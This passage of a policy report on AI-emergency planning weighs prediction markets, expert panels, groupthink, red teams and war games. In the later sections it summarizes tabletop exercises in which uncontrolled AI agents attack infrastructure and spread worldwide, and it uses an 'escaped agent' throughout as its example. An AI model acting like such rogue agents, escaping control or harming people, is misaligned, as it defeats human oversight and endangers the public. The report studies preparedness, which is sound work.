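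More questions would help, but Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Experts are unlikely to answer that many for a playbook, though an agency that asks its analysts for a few probabilities each week could collect them over several years.

Cooke and colleagues think the hardest obstacle is finding analysts who understand the method well enough to explain it, because officials won't adopt something they can't defend to their superiors. A minister should not have to explain the statistics behind the weights during an emergency, so the organiser can give two estimates, one with equal weights and one with performance weights. If both fall on the same side of the threshold for acting, the minister doesn't have to defend either weighting. If not, the decision depends on whether the test questions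 were good, and the minister should see them before choosing.

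## Reading prediction markets

Cooke's method weights experts by testing them. In a prediction market, influence depends on how much people bet, so traders who feel sure can gain influence by betting more, and those who are often wrong lose it as they run out of money. Prices also change by the minute, faster than any panel can update its estimates. Ministers will probably see these prices whether or not a playbook mentions them, because Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, has agreed to supply its data to CNN and CNBC, according to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025).

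### From a price to a probability

A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the chance is 30% expects the contract to pay 30 cents on average, so they have reason to buy it at 20 cents. At 40 cents, the trader would instead pay 60 cents for a "no" contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Trading moves the price until the bets on the two sides balance, and people read a price of 25 cents as a 25% chance.

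The price in a prediction market depends on traders' money as well as their beliefs. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, set out the simplest case, in which all traders have the same budget, bet all of it and care only about their average winnings. The price then equals the share of traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies.

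This matters a lot when experts disagree as much as they do about AI. In the adversarial collaboration, the typical worried participant ended up at a 20% chance of catastrophe and the typical sceptic at 0.12%. Suppose a market had only these two kinds of trader. If the worried traders held 5% of the money, the price would be 5 cents. If they held a fifth or more, it would be 20 cents. Neither price would show who was right. When traders bet more cautiously, the theory puts the price closer to their average belief, but an average of 20% and 0.12% is not much more useful to a minister.

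A market price can be good even if the traders don't resemble the public. On Kalshi's election contracts, people with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found no link between the direction of their bets and the politics of their home areas. A planner reading a contract on AI agents therefore needs to know whether its few heavy traders understand AI agents.

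The meaning of a market's price also depends on the contract's rules. Kalshi ran a market on whether Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, would leave office. After he was killed in 2026, it declined to pay traders who had bet that he would, citing a rule that excluded death (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*). The price therefore didn't measure the chance that Iran would have a new leader. Readers could misread the price of a contract on whether an AI agent will "escape" in the same way.

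### How well prices have matched events

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), the largest recent test, compared prices with outcomes across 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. Sports prices were fairly accurate in the last week before the event but too close to 50% earlier, especially more than a month ahead. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days. Political prices were too close to 50% on both exchanges at almost every point before the event.

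Le's correction, in its simplest form, turns a price *p* into a probability *p\** = *p*^*b* / (*p*^*b* + (1 − *p*)^*b*). If *b* is 1, the price is right, and if *b* is above 1, the price is too close to 50%. For political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a month before the result, *b* was 1.83, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of about 83%.

The correction changes low prices by a bigger factor. A price of 10 cents seems to mean a 10% chance, twice the minister's 5% threshold for suspending the escaped agent's service, but Le's correction lowers it to about 2%. The price would have to reach about 17 cents before the corrected chance passed 5%. These figures are only illustrative, because the simple form leaves out a second term for any general lean towards "yes", and Le's political contracts were mostly about elections and government policy. Le also estimates that roughly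 half of the variation in *b* between kinds of contract is noise. Still, a planner who writes "if the price passes 5 cents" into a playbook has probably set the trigger much lower than intended.

Political prices had the worst calibration of Le's six categories, with an average gap of 11.7 percentage points between price and frequency, against 2.2 or less in the others. They also had the best Brier score, at 0.119, though the scores aren't directly comparable because questions differ in difficulty. Both results are possible because political prices were too close to 50% but still separated what happened from what didn't very well. The Canadian intelligence analysts' forecasts were also too close to 50%, and a simple correction can fix this.

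*Prediction Markets?*, a 2025 study by Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University, reached a less favorable conclusion. It covered more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Prices favored the outcome that occurred in 93% of markets on PredictIt, a smaller exchange, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

Kalshi's head of media relations, Jack Such, objected in DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* that the right measure was calibration, on which he said Kalshi was "almost perfectly accurate". He had a point about the measure, because if an exchange lists 100 contracts at 60 cents and 60 of them pay out, its calibration is perfect even though its prices favor the correct outcome only 60% of the time. The exchanges also listed different questions. Markets on unusual questions, such as whether a candidate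 would say a particular word in a speech, did worst, and once Clinton and Huang accounted for the type of question, Kalshi and Polymarket were about equally accurate. But Such's claim about Kalshi's calibration doesn't hold for politics in Le's data. Two-thirds of the Kalshi trades in that study were on sports, so a figure for the whole exchange mostly describes sports.

The paper's main finding was that prices for the same event differed between exchanges and hardly moved together from day to day, and Clinton told DL News that the paper was not really about accuracy. Contracts on Kamala Harris and Donald Trump should together cost $1, but they didn't on 62 of the 65 days before the election. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a price jump one day tended to reverse the next. Clinton concludes that traders were reacting to one another more than to political news. A duty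 officer who sees a price jump should therefore look for the same jump on a second exchange, and for a reason behind it, before waking anyone.

One rich trader can also hold a price up. During the 2024 campaign, a Frenchman known as Théo had $42 million in bets on a Republican win and at one point owned more than 20% of Polymarket's "yes" contracts on Trump. Théo was right, but that doesn't make the price the view of a crowd.

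Clinton and Huang found no link between how much a market was traded and how accurate it was once they allowed for the type of question. In an analysis of 13,500 markets published in Asterisk (2026), more trading did go with more accuracy, but only in markets that lasted 90 days or longer. Its author is a forecaster who built Google's current internal market and now runs an AI forecasting company.

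Few people trade on the subjects a playbook covers. About 90% of Kalshi's volume is sports betting, according to an article in Asterisk. When the exchange opened in 2021, it listed weekly contracts on Covid cases and vaccinations, which averaged $8,000 in trading. One implied a 3% chance of more than 35,000 cases in Germany, a week before the Omicron variant arrived and the contract paid out. There are a few dozen markets on AI, mostly on which company will have the top-rated model on a given date, and the article argues that they are too poor to inform anyone's decision. Its author has a stake in AI forecasting, which competes with prediction markets, but campaigned for those markets for years. The article also notes that public markets attract enough traders only once a story is already big. They can therefore help officials follow a crisis but are unlikely to give the first warning.

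### Events years away

Suppose an event is certain to happen, and a contract on it will pay $1 in five years. At 4% interest, 82 cents in a savings account grows to $1 in that time, so nobody should pay more than 82 cents for the contract. Anyone who reads that price as a probability will think there is an 18% chance that the event won't happen.

Prices for unlikely events can stay too high for the same reason. Imagine a five-year contract on an AI disaster whose true chance is 1%, trading at 12 cents. A trader who knows this can pay 88 cents for a "no" contract, which will be worth 99 cents on average. In a savings account, the 88 cents would become $1.07. The trader therefore has no reason to bet against the price until it rises above about 19 cents. A minister whose threshold for acting is 5% could look at that price for years and wrongly believe the country was in danger, even though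 the traders were acting sensibly.

Page and Clemen showed that the prices of distant events are biased towards 50% when stakes earn no interest. They then checked 1,787 markets on Intrade, an exchange popular in the 2000s. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. The gap was larger for political contracts, at 10.9% and 92.8%, and the bias was worse with more than 100 days to go. They concluded that markets on events a year or more away would either fail to produce a price or produce a biased one.

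The obvious fix is to pay interest on stakes, and the big exchanges now do. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions, but only to users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket pays 4% on positions in certain markets and says this is to keep long-term prices accurate. Both companies can change their rates at any time, so traders can't count on the current rate for a five-year bet.

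How much Kalshi's 3.5% interest helps depends on what else traders could do with their money. If the alternative is a savings account at 4%, Kalshi almost matches it, and the well-informed trader in the example would start trading once the price passed about 3 cents instead of 19. A trader who can make 10% a year by betting on football would wait until about 27 cents. Intrade also paid interest on balances above $20,000, but its long-term prices were still biased. Page and Clemen suspect that the best traders had better uses for their money.

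### Bets on catastrophe

Contracts on human extinction have a worse problem, which interest can't solve, because nobody could collect if it happened. A buyer of "yes" loses if humanity survives and is dead if it doesn't, so the contract is worth nothing to a selfish trader at any level of risk. A buyer of "no" gets paid if humanity survives. The price of "yes" should therefore be near zero whether the chance of extinction is 0.38% or 30%, so a 1-cent price is not evidence of safety.

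Smaller disasters distort prices less, and can make them too low or too high. If AI agents shut down the banks, the exchange may not be able to pay, and the dollars may buy less, which makes "yes" less attractive. But a company that would lose heavily might buy "yes" as insurance, paying 8 cents for a 5% chance of $1, just as people pay more for fire insurance than fires cost them on average.

US law may also rule out prediction markets on deadly AI crises. In November 2026 the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would stop federally regulated exchanges from offering contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations or an individual's death. It also covers contracts whose outcome is likely to depend mainly on someone's death, even if the wording never mentions it. The House had not yet voted. The bill would probably ban a contract on whether an AI-driven event will kill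 at least 50 people, which is close to what the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in 2026. Forecasters could still answer that question in a survey.

### Prices with an "if" in them

A minister most wants to know whether suspending the service would help, and a conditional market seems suited to that question. One contract pays out if serious harm follows a suspension, another if it follows a decision not to suspend, and the exchange refunds trades in the contract for the decision not taken. The difference between the two prices appears to show the effect of a suspension.

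Governments suspend services when things look bad. Suppose that one escaped agent in five is dangerous. Without a suspension, a dangerous agent does serious harm 40% of the time and the others 1% of the time. A suspension halves both figures. Officials can often tell the two kinds apart, so they suspend services in 90% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the others.

| | Share of all cases | Chance of serious harm |
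|---|---|---|
| Officials suspend the service | 26% | 14% |
| Officials leave it running | 74% | 2% |

Perfectly informed traders would price the contracts at 14 cents and 2 cents. From these prices, a minister would conclude that suspending a service makes serious harm seven times as likely, when it actually halves the danger. The prices are correct, but they reflect the risk to expect after hearing that officials have ordered a suspension, not the effect of the suspension.

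The standard way to establish cause and effect is to randomize. If officials decided by coin toss whether to order a suspension, the cases with and without one would otherwise be alike on average. No minister will do this when an AI agent has escaped, but a government could randomize smaller choices, such as which of two reporting procedures a company has to follow this year. Asterisk notes that few people use conditional forecasts, even on Metaculus, which has experimented with them.

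Ordinary prices also become less reliable once officials start to act on them. A playbook might order a suspension whenever the price of a contract on serious harm passes 5 cents. Suppose the chance of harm is 30% without a suspension and 2% with one. If the price is 30 cents, traders know that officials will act, so the contract is worth 2 cents and they sell. At 2 cents officials won't act, so the contract is worth 30 cents and traders buy, which means no price is consistent with the rule. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2010) analyses the same circular problem for bank supervisors who watch share prices. It finds that prices become less informative when supervisors use them, and that supervisors learn most from a market when they also have good information of their own.

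A trigger tied to a market price also gives people an incentive to manipulate that price. A developer facing a suspension that would cost it $2 billion has a strong reason to spend $100,000 on "no" contracts, which is more than the $82,000 median trading volume Asterisk reports for markets on risks such as wars and epidemics. The evidence on manipulation is mixed. Page and Clemen cite experiments in which markets resisted it, a model in which manipulators improve prices by giving other traders someone to bet against, and a successful attempt on the Iowa Electronic Markets, an academic exchange. The reassuring results depend on other traders having the money and knowledge to counter the manipulation, and a thin market on AI agents may not have such traders.

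People can also manipulate the event. An engineer who bets that a company will report a break-in by the end of March can make sure that it does.

### The Pentagon's market and the spies' market

The US government has tried to use markets for security before. In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was about to open the Policy Analysis Market, in which people would have traded on political, economic and military developments in the Middle East. Its website listed the assassination of Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of Jordan's king as events traders might bet on. On 28 July two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the plan as a way to bet on terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day.

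The senators' objection was mainly moral, and it had force, because a government that sets up such a market invites people to profit from murder. They also worried that terrorists would bet on their own attacks. The economist Robin Hanson, who helped design the market, has argued that the press misdescribed it and that the examples were never its purpose. The moral objection can hold even if he is right. A planner who wants a market on AI emergencies should expect politicians to publicize its most objectionable contract.

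The US intelligence agencies had more success with a private market. From 2010, staff with security clearances could trade on world events in the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, using points instead of money. *Comparative Evaluation of the Forecast Accuracy of Analysis Reports and a Prediction Market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market's prices with ordinary intelligence reports on the same questions. The reports seldom gave numbers, so five analysts who hadn't written them read each one and estimated the probability it implied. The market was significantly more accurate.

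David Mandel, who had checked the Canadian forecasts, replied in 2019 with a commentary whose title begins *Too Soon to Tell*. The five analysts' own forecasts were as accurate as the market's, and slightly more accurate after they had read the reports. The probabilities they attributed to the reports also followed their own opinions closely, so it isn't clear that Stastny and Lehner had measured the reports' accuracy at all. Mandel's reanalysis suggests that the market performed respectably, about as well as one careful analyst with access to the reports.

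The agencies let the market lapse after about ten years. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed officials for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* and attributed the lapse more to bureaucratic obstacles than to poor forecasts. An internal market gives analysts a public score and managers a number that may contradict their report, and few people in either group asked for this.

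### Insider bets on Venezuela and Iran

In January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Prosecutors say Gannon Van Dyke, a Special Forces master sergeant who helped plan the raid, bet $33,934 on Polymarket beforehand and turned it into more than $400,000. The charges include unlawful use of confidential government information, theft of non-public government information, commodities fraud and wire fraud, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026). He pleaded not guilty, and when the trial opened in December his lawyer denied that he had used inside information, according to ABC News' *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro’s capture* (2026).

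There were suspicious bets on Iran too. In February 2026 Israeli prosecutors charged a military reservist and a civilian with using classified information to bet on Polymarket, reportedly on the timing of Israel's strikes on Iran the previous June. After the US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the blockchain analysis firm Bubblemaps pointed to six accounts that had made about $1 million betting on a strike by that date. Nobody has publicly shown who owned them. By August Polymarket had referred dozens of its own traders to the US Justice Department (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*).

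Insiders also make such markets worth reading. In June 2025, when Trump said he was considering a strike on Iran's nuclear programme, many Middle East experts dismissed the idea. Asterisk reports that prediction markets put the chance of strikes that week at 58%, and the bombers were already on their way. Some of that accuracy may have come from ordinary good judgment. If some of it came from people who had seen the plans, the price was accurate because soldiers were leaking, and Iran could see the price as easily as anyone in Washington.

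The Maduro case suggests that a leak doesn't guarantee a useful price. Turning $33,934 into a little over $400,000 means paying about 8 cents for each dollar paid out. So if the charges are true, someone who knew about the raid was trading while the price still implied that it was very unlikely. Insiders profit only while the price is wrong, so they have reason to buy quietly and in small amounts. Their trading puts the operation at risk every time, but the public learns something from the price only when an insider is greedy or careless enough to move it.

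In an AI emergency, the insiders would be the developer's staff. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI had bet in July 2026 that an AI company would soon admit to breaking into a government system. A rising price might have led Australian officials to ask questions weeks before the company's email. But criminals would also have learned from it that some government system had an unpatched security hole. The price would also have been a very poor warning, since it could not have identified Medicare. A protected hotline would let engineers give the same warning privately and in detail.

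The law on insider trading in prediction markets is unsettled. In October, the judge in the Maduro case was still considering whether the bets amounted to insider trading at all (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). Bills in Congress have mostly aimed at politicians. One from June would stop members of Congress from betting on policy and elections (Revell, 2026, *New bill would ban lawmakers, their families from betting on prediction markets*). Another, announced in December, would bar the president, Congress and Supreme Court justices from prediction markets (Tupikova, 2026, *Crow, Levin Unveil Bill Barring Officials From Prediction Markets*). Neither is aimed at engineers in AI companies. Without waiting for Congress, a playbook can forbid anyone who opens the incident file, including the developer's staff and outside consultants,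 from trading on anything connected with the incident.

### Markets against polls, panels and meetings

Planners who like the idea of a market but worry about leaks can instead ask the same people for probabilities and score their forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared the two approaches in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, using the tournaments that produced the superforecasters. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 volunteers to either a market, which ranked them by earnings, or a "prediction poll", which ranked them by Brier score. Some poll participants worked alone and others in teams. The volunteers forecast 261 events over two years.

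The market beat the simple average of the poll. But when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the result away from 50% to correct for underconfidence, the team polls beat the market. Their advantage was largest early in long-running questions, which is the period a playbook writer cares about most and when real-money markets suffer from the interest problem. The comparison isn't quite even, since the researchers adjusted the polls' forecasts but not the market's prices, and Le's results suggest that political prices would also benefit from a push away from 50%. Even so, the polls worked without traders to take the other side of a bet, and they recorded who believed what.

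In *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets on an Estimation Task*, Graefe and Armstrong (2011) split 227 people into 44 groups, 11 for each method, and asked them ten factual questions with percentages for answers. (In a nominal group, people write down their estimates, discuss them in person and then estimate again alone.) Overall, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi beat the ordinary meeting on two questions and lost on none, while the market lost to the meeting on three and won on none. The market improved little on a plain average of its members' first guesses, and its participants were the least satisfied and found their method the hardest.

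That experiment put markets at a disadvantage because the groups were small and nobody knew anything the others didn't, whereas a market is supposed to draw out private knowledge. But an emergency team is also small, and few of its members will have traded before. If a dozen officials and engineers need to estimate when a hospital's systems will be back, they will do better to write down probabilities, as in a Delphi panel or a scored poll, than to learn to trade during the emergency.

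Public prices are still useful because they are free to watch. A playbook could have the duty officer check two exchanges every hour and phone the developer if both prices jump without any news to explain it. The call commits the government to nothing, so a false alarm or a manipulated price would waste only a few minutes. The officer should ask what the developer has seen in the past 24 hours, and shouldn't mention the price until the developer has answered.

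## Groupthink, red teams and war games

Delphi panels, weighted scores and prediction markets all keep people somewhat apart while they make their estimates. Eventually, though, a small group of officials has to meet and turn the estimates into a plan, and the group can lose knowledge that its members brought to the meeting.

### Janis's theory of groupthink

Irving Janis, an American psychologist, proposed the theory of groupthink in the early 1970s to explain why capable people sometimes make terrible decisions together. In groupthink, a close group drifts towards agreement and so fails to weigh alternatives. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, lists the four decisions Janis started from: the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences in 1941, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. Janis compared them with two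 successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

According to *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998), Janis expected groupthink in a close-knit group that has little contact with outside experts, searches carelessly for information and has a leader who pushes a particular solution. He thought stress adds to the danger, especially when members have lost confidence and see little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's.

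Members then start to feel invulnerable and morally right. They explain away warnings, stereotype their opponents and keep their doubts to themselves, so everyone mistakes silence for agreement. The group puts pressure on anyone who objects, and some members become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information away from the group. The group considers few options and never properly examines the risks of the one it prefers.

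Janis advised leaders to keep quiet about their own preference at first and ask everyone for objections. He also recommended having separate groups work on the same question and outside experts challenge the members. At each meeting, he wanted somebody to play devil's advocate by arguing against the favoured option, whatever their own view. Once the group had nearly decided, it was to hold a "second-chance" meeting to hear any remaining doubts.

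Groupthink theory became famous long before researchers tested it properly. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years, none of which had confirmed the full sequence from conditions to symptoms to bad decisions. In laboratory studies, groups whose members liked one another did not make worse decisions, and threats rarely made a difference. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) found that researchers had still adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

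Janis's warning about leaders has held up better. In the experiment in *Testing the groupthink model*, groups whose leaders promoted their own solution discussed fewer facts, decided faster and showed more symptoms of groupthink than other groups. Esser also describes an analysis of ten historical decisions in which faulty organisation and procedures led to groupthink, while closeness among members and outside pressure hardly mattered. The jury in the trial of the carmaker John DeLorean met five of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed no symptoms, which the researchers attributed mostly to its methodical procedures. This is encouraging because planners can set procedures, such as who speaks first, even though they can't control how much officials like each other.

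Esser's review also helps with choosing a remedy. One psychologist who reanalysed Janis's cases concluded that in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam cases, members had agreed in public without being convinced, while in the others they had come to believe what the group believed. An anonymous questionnaire can uncover private doubts, but if members have none, the group needs outsiders.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

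In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies sent Congress a joint judgment on Iraq's weapons, called a National Intelligence Estimate, which they had written in about three weeks. Most of them concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Much of their evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts believed the tubes were parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

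The government's centrifuge specialists, at the Department of Energy, thought the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. The dimensions matched those of a small artillery rocket that Iraq already made. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the specialists' view and also doubted there was enough evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no active programme and concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

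The CIA had its own expert support from army specialists in foreign weapons, who had wrongly advised that the tubes were poorly suited to rockets. The Energy Department weakened its dissent by agreeing, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. A reader counting agencies would have found that only the State Department's rejected the main conclusion.

The classified estimate recorded both dissents, but they became less clear as officials summarised it. The public version, released the same month, said that most specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges and that some thought they were for conventional weapons. Readers could not tell that "some" included the government's own centrifuge experts. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, told the UN Security Council that opinions differed but that most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges.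 These summaries reported what most experts thought, but the experts' knowledge of centrifuges mattered more than their number.

Analysts also spent too much effort on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge. With enough modification they could, but that was weak evidence without considering how well the tubes suited rockets. Suppose, with invented figures, that the two purposes seemed equally likely at first, and that a centrifuge builder would choose those dimensions 5% of the time and a rocket maker 50% of the time. Given the dimensions, the chance that the tubes were for centrifuges would fall from 50% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.50), or about 9%.

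The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that a "group think" dynamic had led analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as proof, and that managers had not used the methods they already had for challenging assumptions. Janis's theory fits only part of this, because the CIA and the Energy Department had argued about Iraq's aluminium tubes for more than a year and their analysts were hardly a close-knit group. But they shared the assumption that Saddam Hussein was hiding something. That was a reasonable starting point, since after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors had found a much larger nuclear programme than the CIA expected.

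### Britain's plan for an influenza pandemic

Britain's pandemic planners had much less disagreement among them to begin with. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) found that the government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and assumed influenza. The 2019 national risk assessment included a flu pandemic that would kill 820,000 people and an outbreak of a new disease that would kill 200. Neither scenario matched Covid-19, a new disease whose death toll fell between those figures.

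The Department of Health and Social Care chose these scenarios, relying on 2013 advice from a committee on dangerous pathogens. The committee had said that an outbreak of a new disease was likely but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The department nevertheless based its scenario entirely on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, giving a figure of 200 deaths and leaving out the committee's caution. The focus on flu had wide support because experts throughout the Western world considered it the greatest large-scale health threat, and Hallett says that it still is.

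Two chief scientific advisers did object to parts of the system. Mark Walport told the prime minister in 2013 that departments made too little use of the risk assessment to prevent disasters, and repeated the point to officials twice in 2014. Patrick Vallance wrote in July 2019 that the assessment neglected the ways one risk can set off another. The official in charge agreed to explore this, but the pandemic began first.

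Neither objection was about the focus on flu, and Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer from 2010 to 2019, could not recall any debate about adding other kinds of pandemic to the strategy. Members of the committee on new respiratory viruses said the department set their agenda and that they had no time left to consider the unexpected. One former chair thought that was how a government committee should work. Christopher Whitty, a later chief medical officer, held that advisers should spend about a fifth of their time on questions nobody has asked them, and Hallett preferred that approach.

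The government also ran Exercise Alice in February 2016, which simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus, growing from three patients to 50 cases. The participants discussed South Korea's use of quarantine and agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to scale up testing and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The department never assigned the actions to anyone, and officials completed only some of them.

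Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, involved more than 950 representatives of government departments, health services and local bodies. Its scenario began in the seventh week of a flu pandemic, too late for the players to practise stopping the virus early. The organisers concluded that Britain could not cope with a severe pandemic. A committee of ministers discussed pandemic flu the following February, but nobody mentioned that conclusion, and the committee never met again.

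Hallett attributes the failures at least partly to groupthink. Nine witnesses and a professional institute explicitly blamed it, while two witnesses rejected the idea. Several of the nine were former ministers, for whom the diagnosis is convenient because it spreads the blame. Hallett also uses the word more loosely than Janis did, to mean people in a group thinking about the same things in the same way. In The Psychologist, Aldag, a longstanding critic of the theory, cites two social psychologists who argued that blaming groupthink for mistakes over Covid hid their real causes.

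Hallett's own evidence includes some of those reasons. The head of the emergency planning secretariat said it lacked the capacity to prepare for several pandemic scenarios. Planning for a no-deal Brexit took staff from other work, and the board created to follow up Cygnus did not meet for a year. Outside critics might have questioned the focus on flu, but they could not have supplied the missing staff or carried out the actions from Exercise Alice.

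### Red teams and devil's advocates

A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan or its assumptions. A devil's advocate does the same job alone, usually as a member of the group making the decision. Hallett recommended that all four UK governments use red teams for emergency planning and recruit them from outside government, since outsiders have less reason to fear for their careers. She wanted the teams to include both specialists and people who know nothing about the subject but are good at spotting weak arguments.

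The idea was not new. The Ministry of Defence had published guidance on red teams in 2010, and "challenge groups" had helped with the risk assessments that missed Covid-19. At least one group of outside experts had little say in what it examined. A red team with the same restriction could have spent months improving the estimate of flu deaths without asking about other viruses.

Ministers agreed that red teams work but did not commit to using outsiders, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), Hallett complained that the government's reply gave too little detail on many of the recommendations. The UK Government's June update (2025) marked another recommendation as closed, but not the one on red teams. Scottish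 officials had promised to scope the idea by July 2025, according to the Scottish Government's progress report, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026).

Some experimental evidence supports assigning critics. In 1990, the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier studies and found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that only received an expert's recommendation. In other experiments, though, members of groups that argued this way were less satisfied with the process than members of groups that sought consensus.

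But in 2001 Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and colleagues found that groups produced more good solutions when someone sincerely held a minority view than when someone played devil's advocate. This was true for all three versions of the role they tested. In related work, a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more reasons for what they already believed.

These results are compatible because the researchers made different comparisons. An assigned critic seems to be better than no critic but worse than someone who sincerely disagrees. People can discount an argument when they know the speaker was assigned to make it, and a role-player has less reason to keep pressing after a weak answer. The participants were mostly students discussing invented problems for about an hour, and experts with careers at stake may behave differently.

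Sincere critics of an AI playbook are easy to recruit because the experts already disagree. The red team could include a specialist who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic who puts it at 0.1%. The specialist would probably argue that the triggers are too slow, and the sceptic that false alarms would do too much harm.

A red team can also be wrong, particularly when its organisers choose members for the answer they will give. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outsiders, later known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet strength. The members already thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet threat, and several of their claims about Soviet weapons turned out to be exaggerated.

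### War games about advanced AI

In a war game, people play out decisions in a made-up crisis. The simplest form is a tabletop exercise, in which they talk through what they would do. RAND's Day After exercises are the largest published series on advanced AI. Girven, of RAND, reported that over the previous year the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, so the average was about 13 players a session.

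*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four game sessions from the spring of 2025 in which players took the roles of senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

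Of the 50 players, seven were current or former top officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In one session, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The findings are therefore better evidence of how well-informed people reason in such a crisis than of what a president's advisers would do.

Players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they suspected.

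| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess about who is responsible in the first hours could rule out the right response. But a playbook that starts with "identify the attacker" might leave officials stuck for days. The players suggested steps that would make sense whoever was responsible: protecting critical systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots. Playbooks could include these steps now.

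They also did not know which systems to unplug first, or whether the government could shut down only the riskiest ones. Many doubted that anything would work once AI agents had spread so far. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive responses, which is worrying given the research on hawkish bias.

European officials had trouble at an earlier stage. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers three sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the government had funded its developer.

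With no agreed threshold for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had no independent way to check how dangerous the model was, so they relied on the developer's own assessment. Restricting the model would have meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. Then a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safeguards, and the officials lost the leverage they had over the first developer. A playbook that relies on ordering a company to suspend its service offers no way to deal with a model that anyone can download.

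The needs identified in these games depend on the scenarios used. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, propose better biological surveillance and more counterintelligence, which Smith's players had no reason to request. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a longer, full-day exercise in 2025. The resulting think-tank report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios but calls its own findings preliminary.

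### What companies rehearse

Axios reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were also privately working through scenarios for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

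OpenAI confirmed its teams hold preparedness exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Neither company has published results from the exercises Curi describes, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone found a fault or fixed it.

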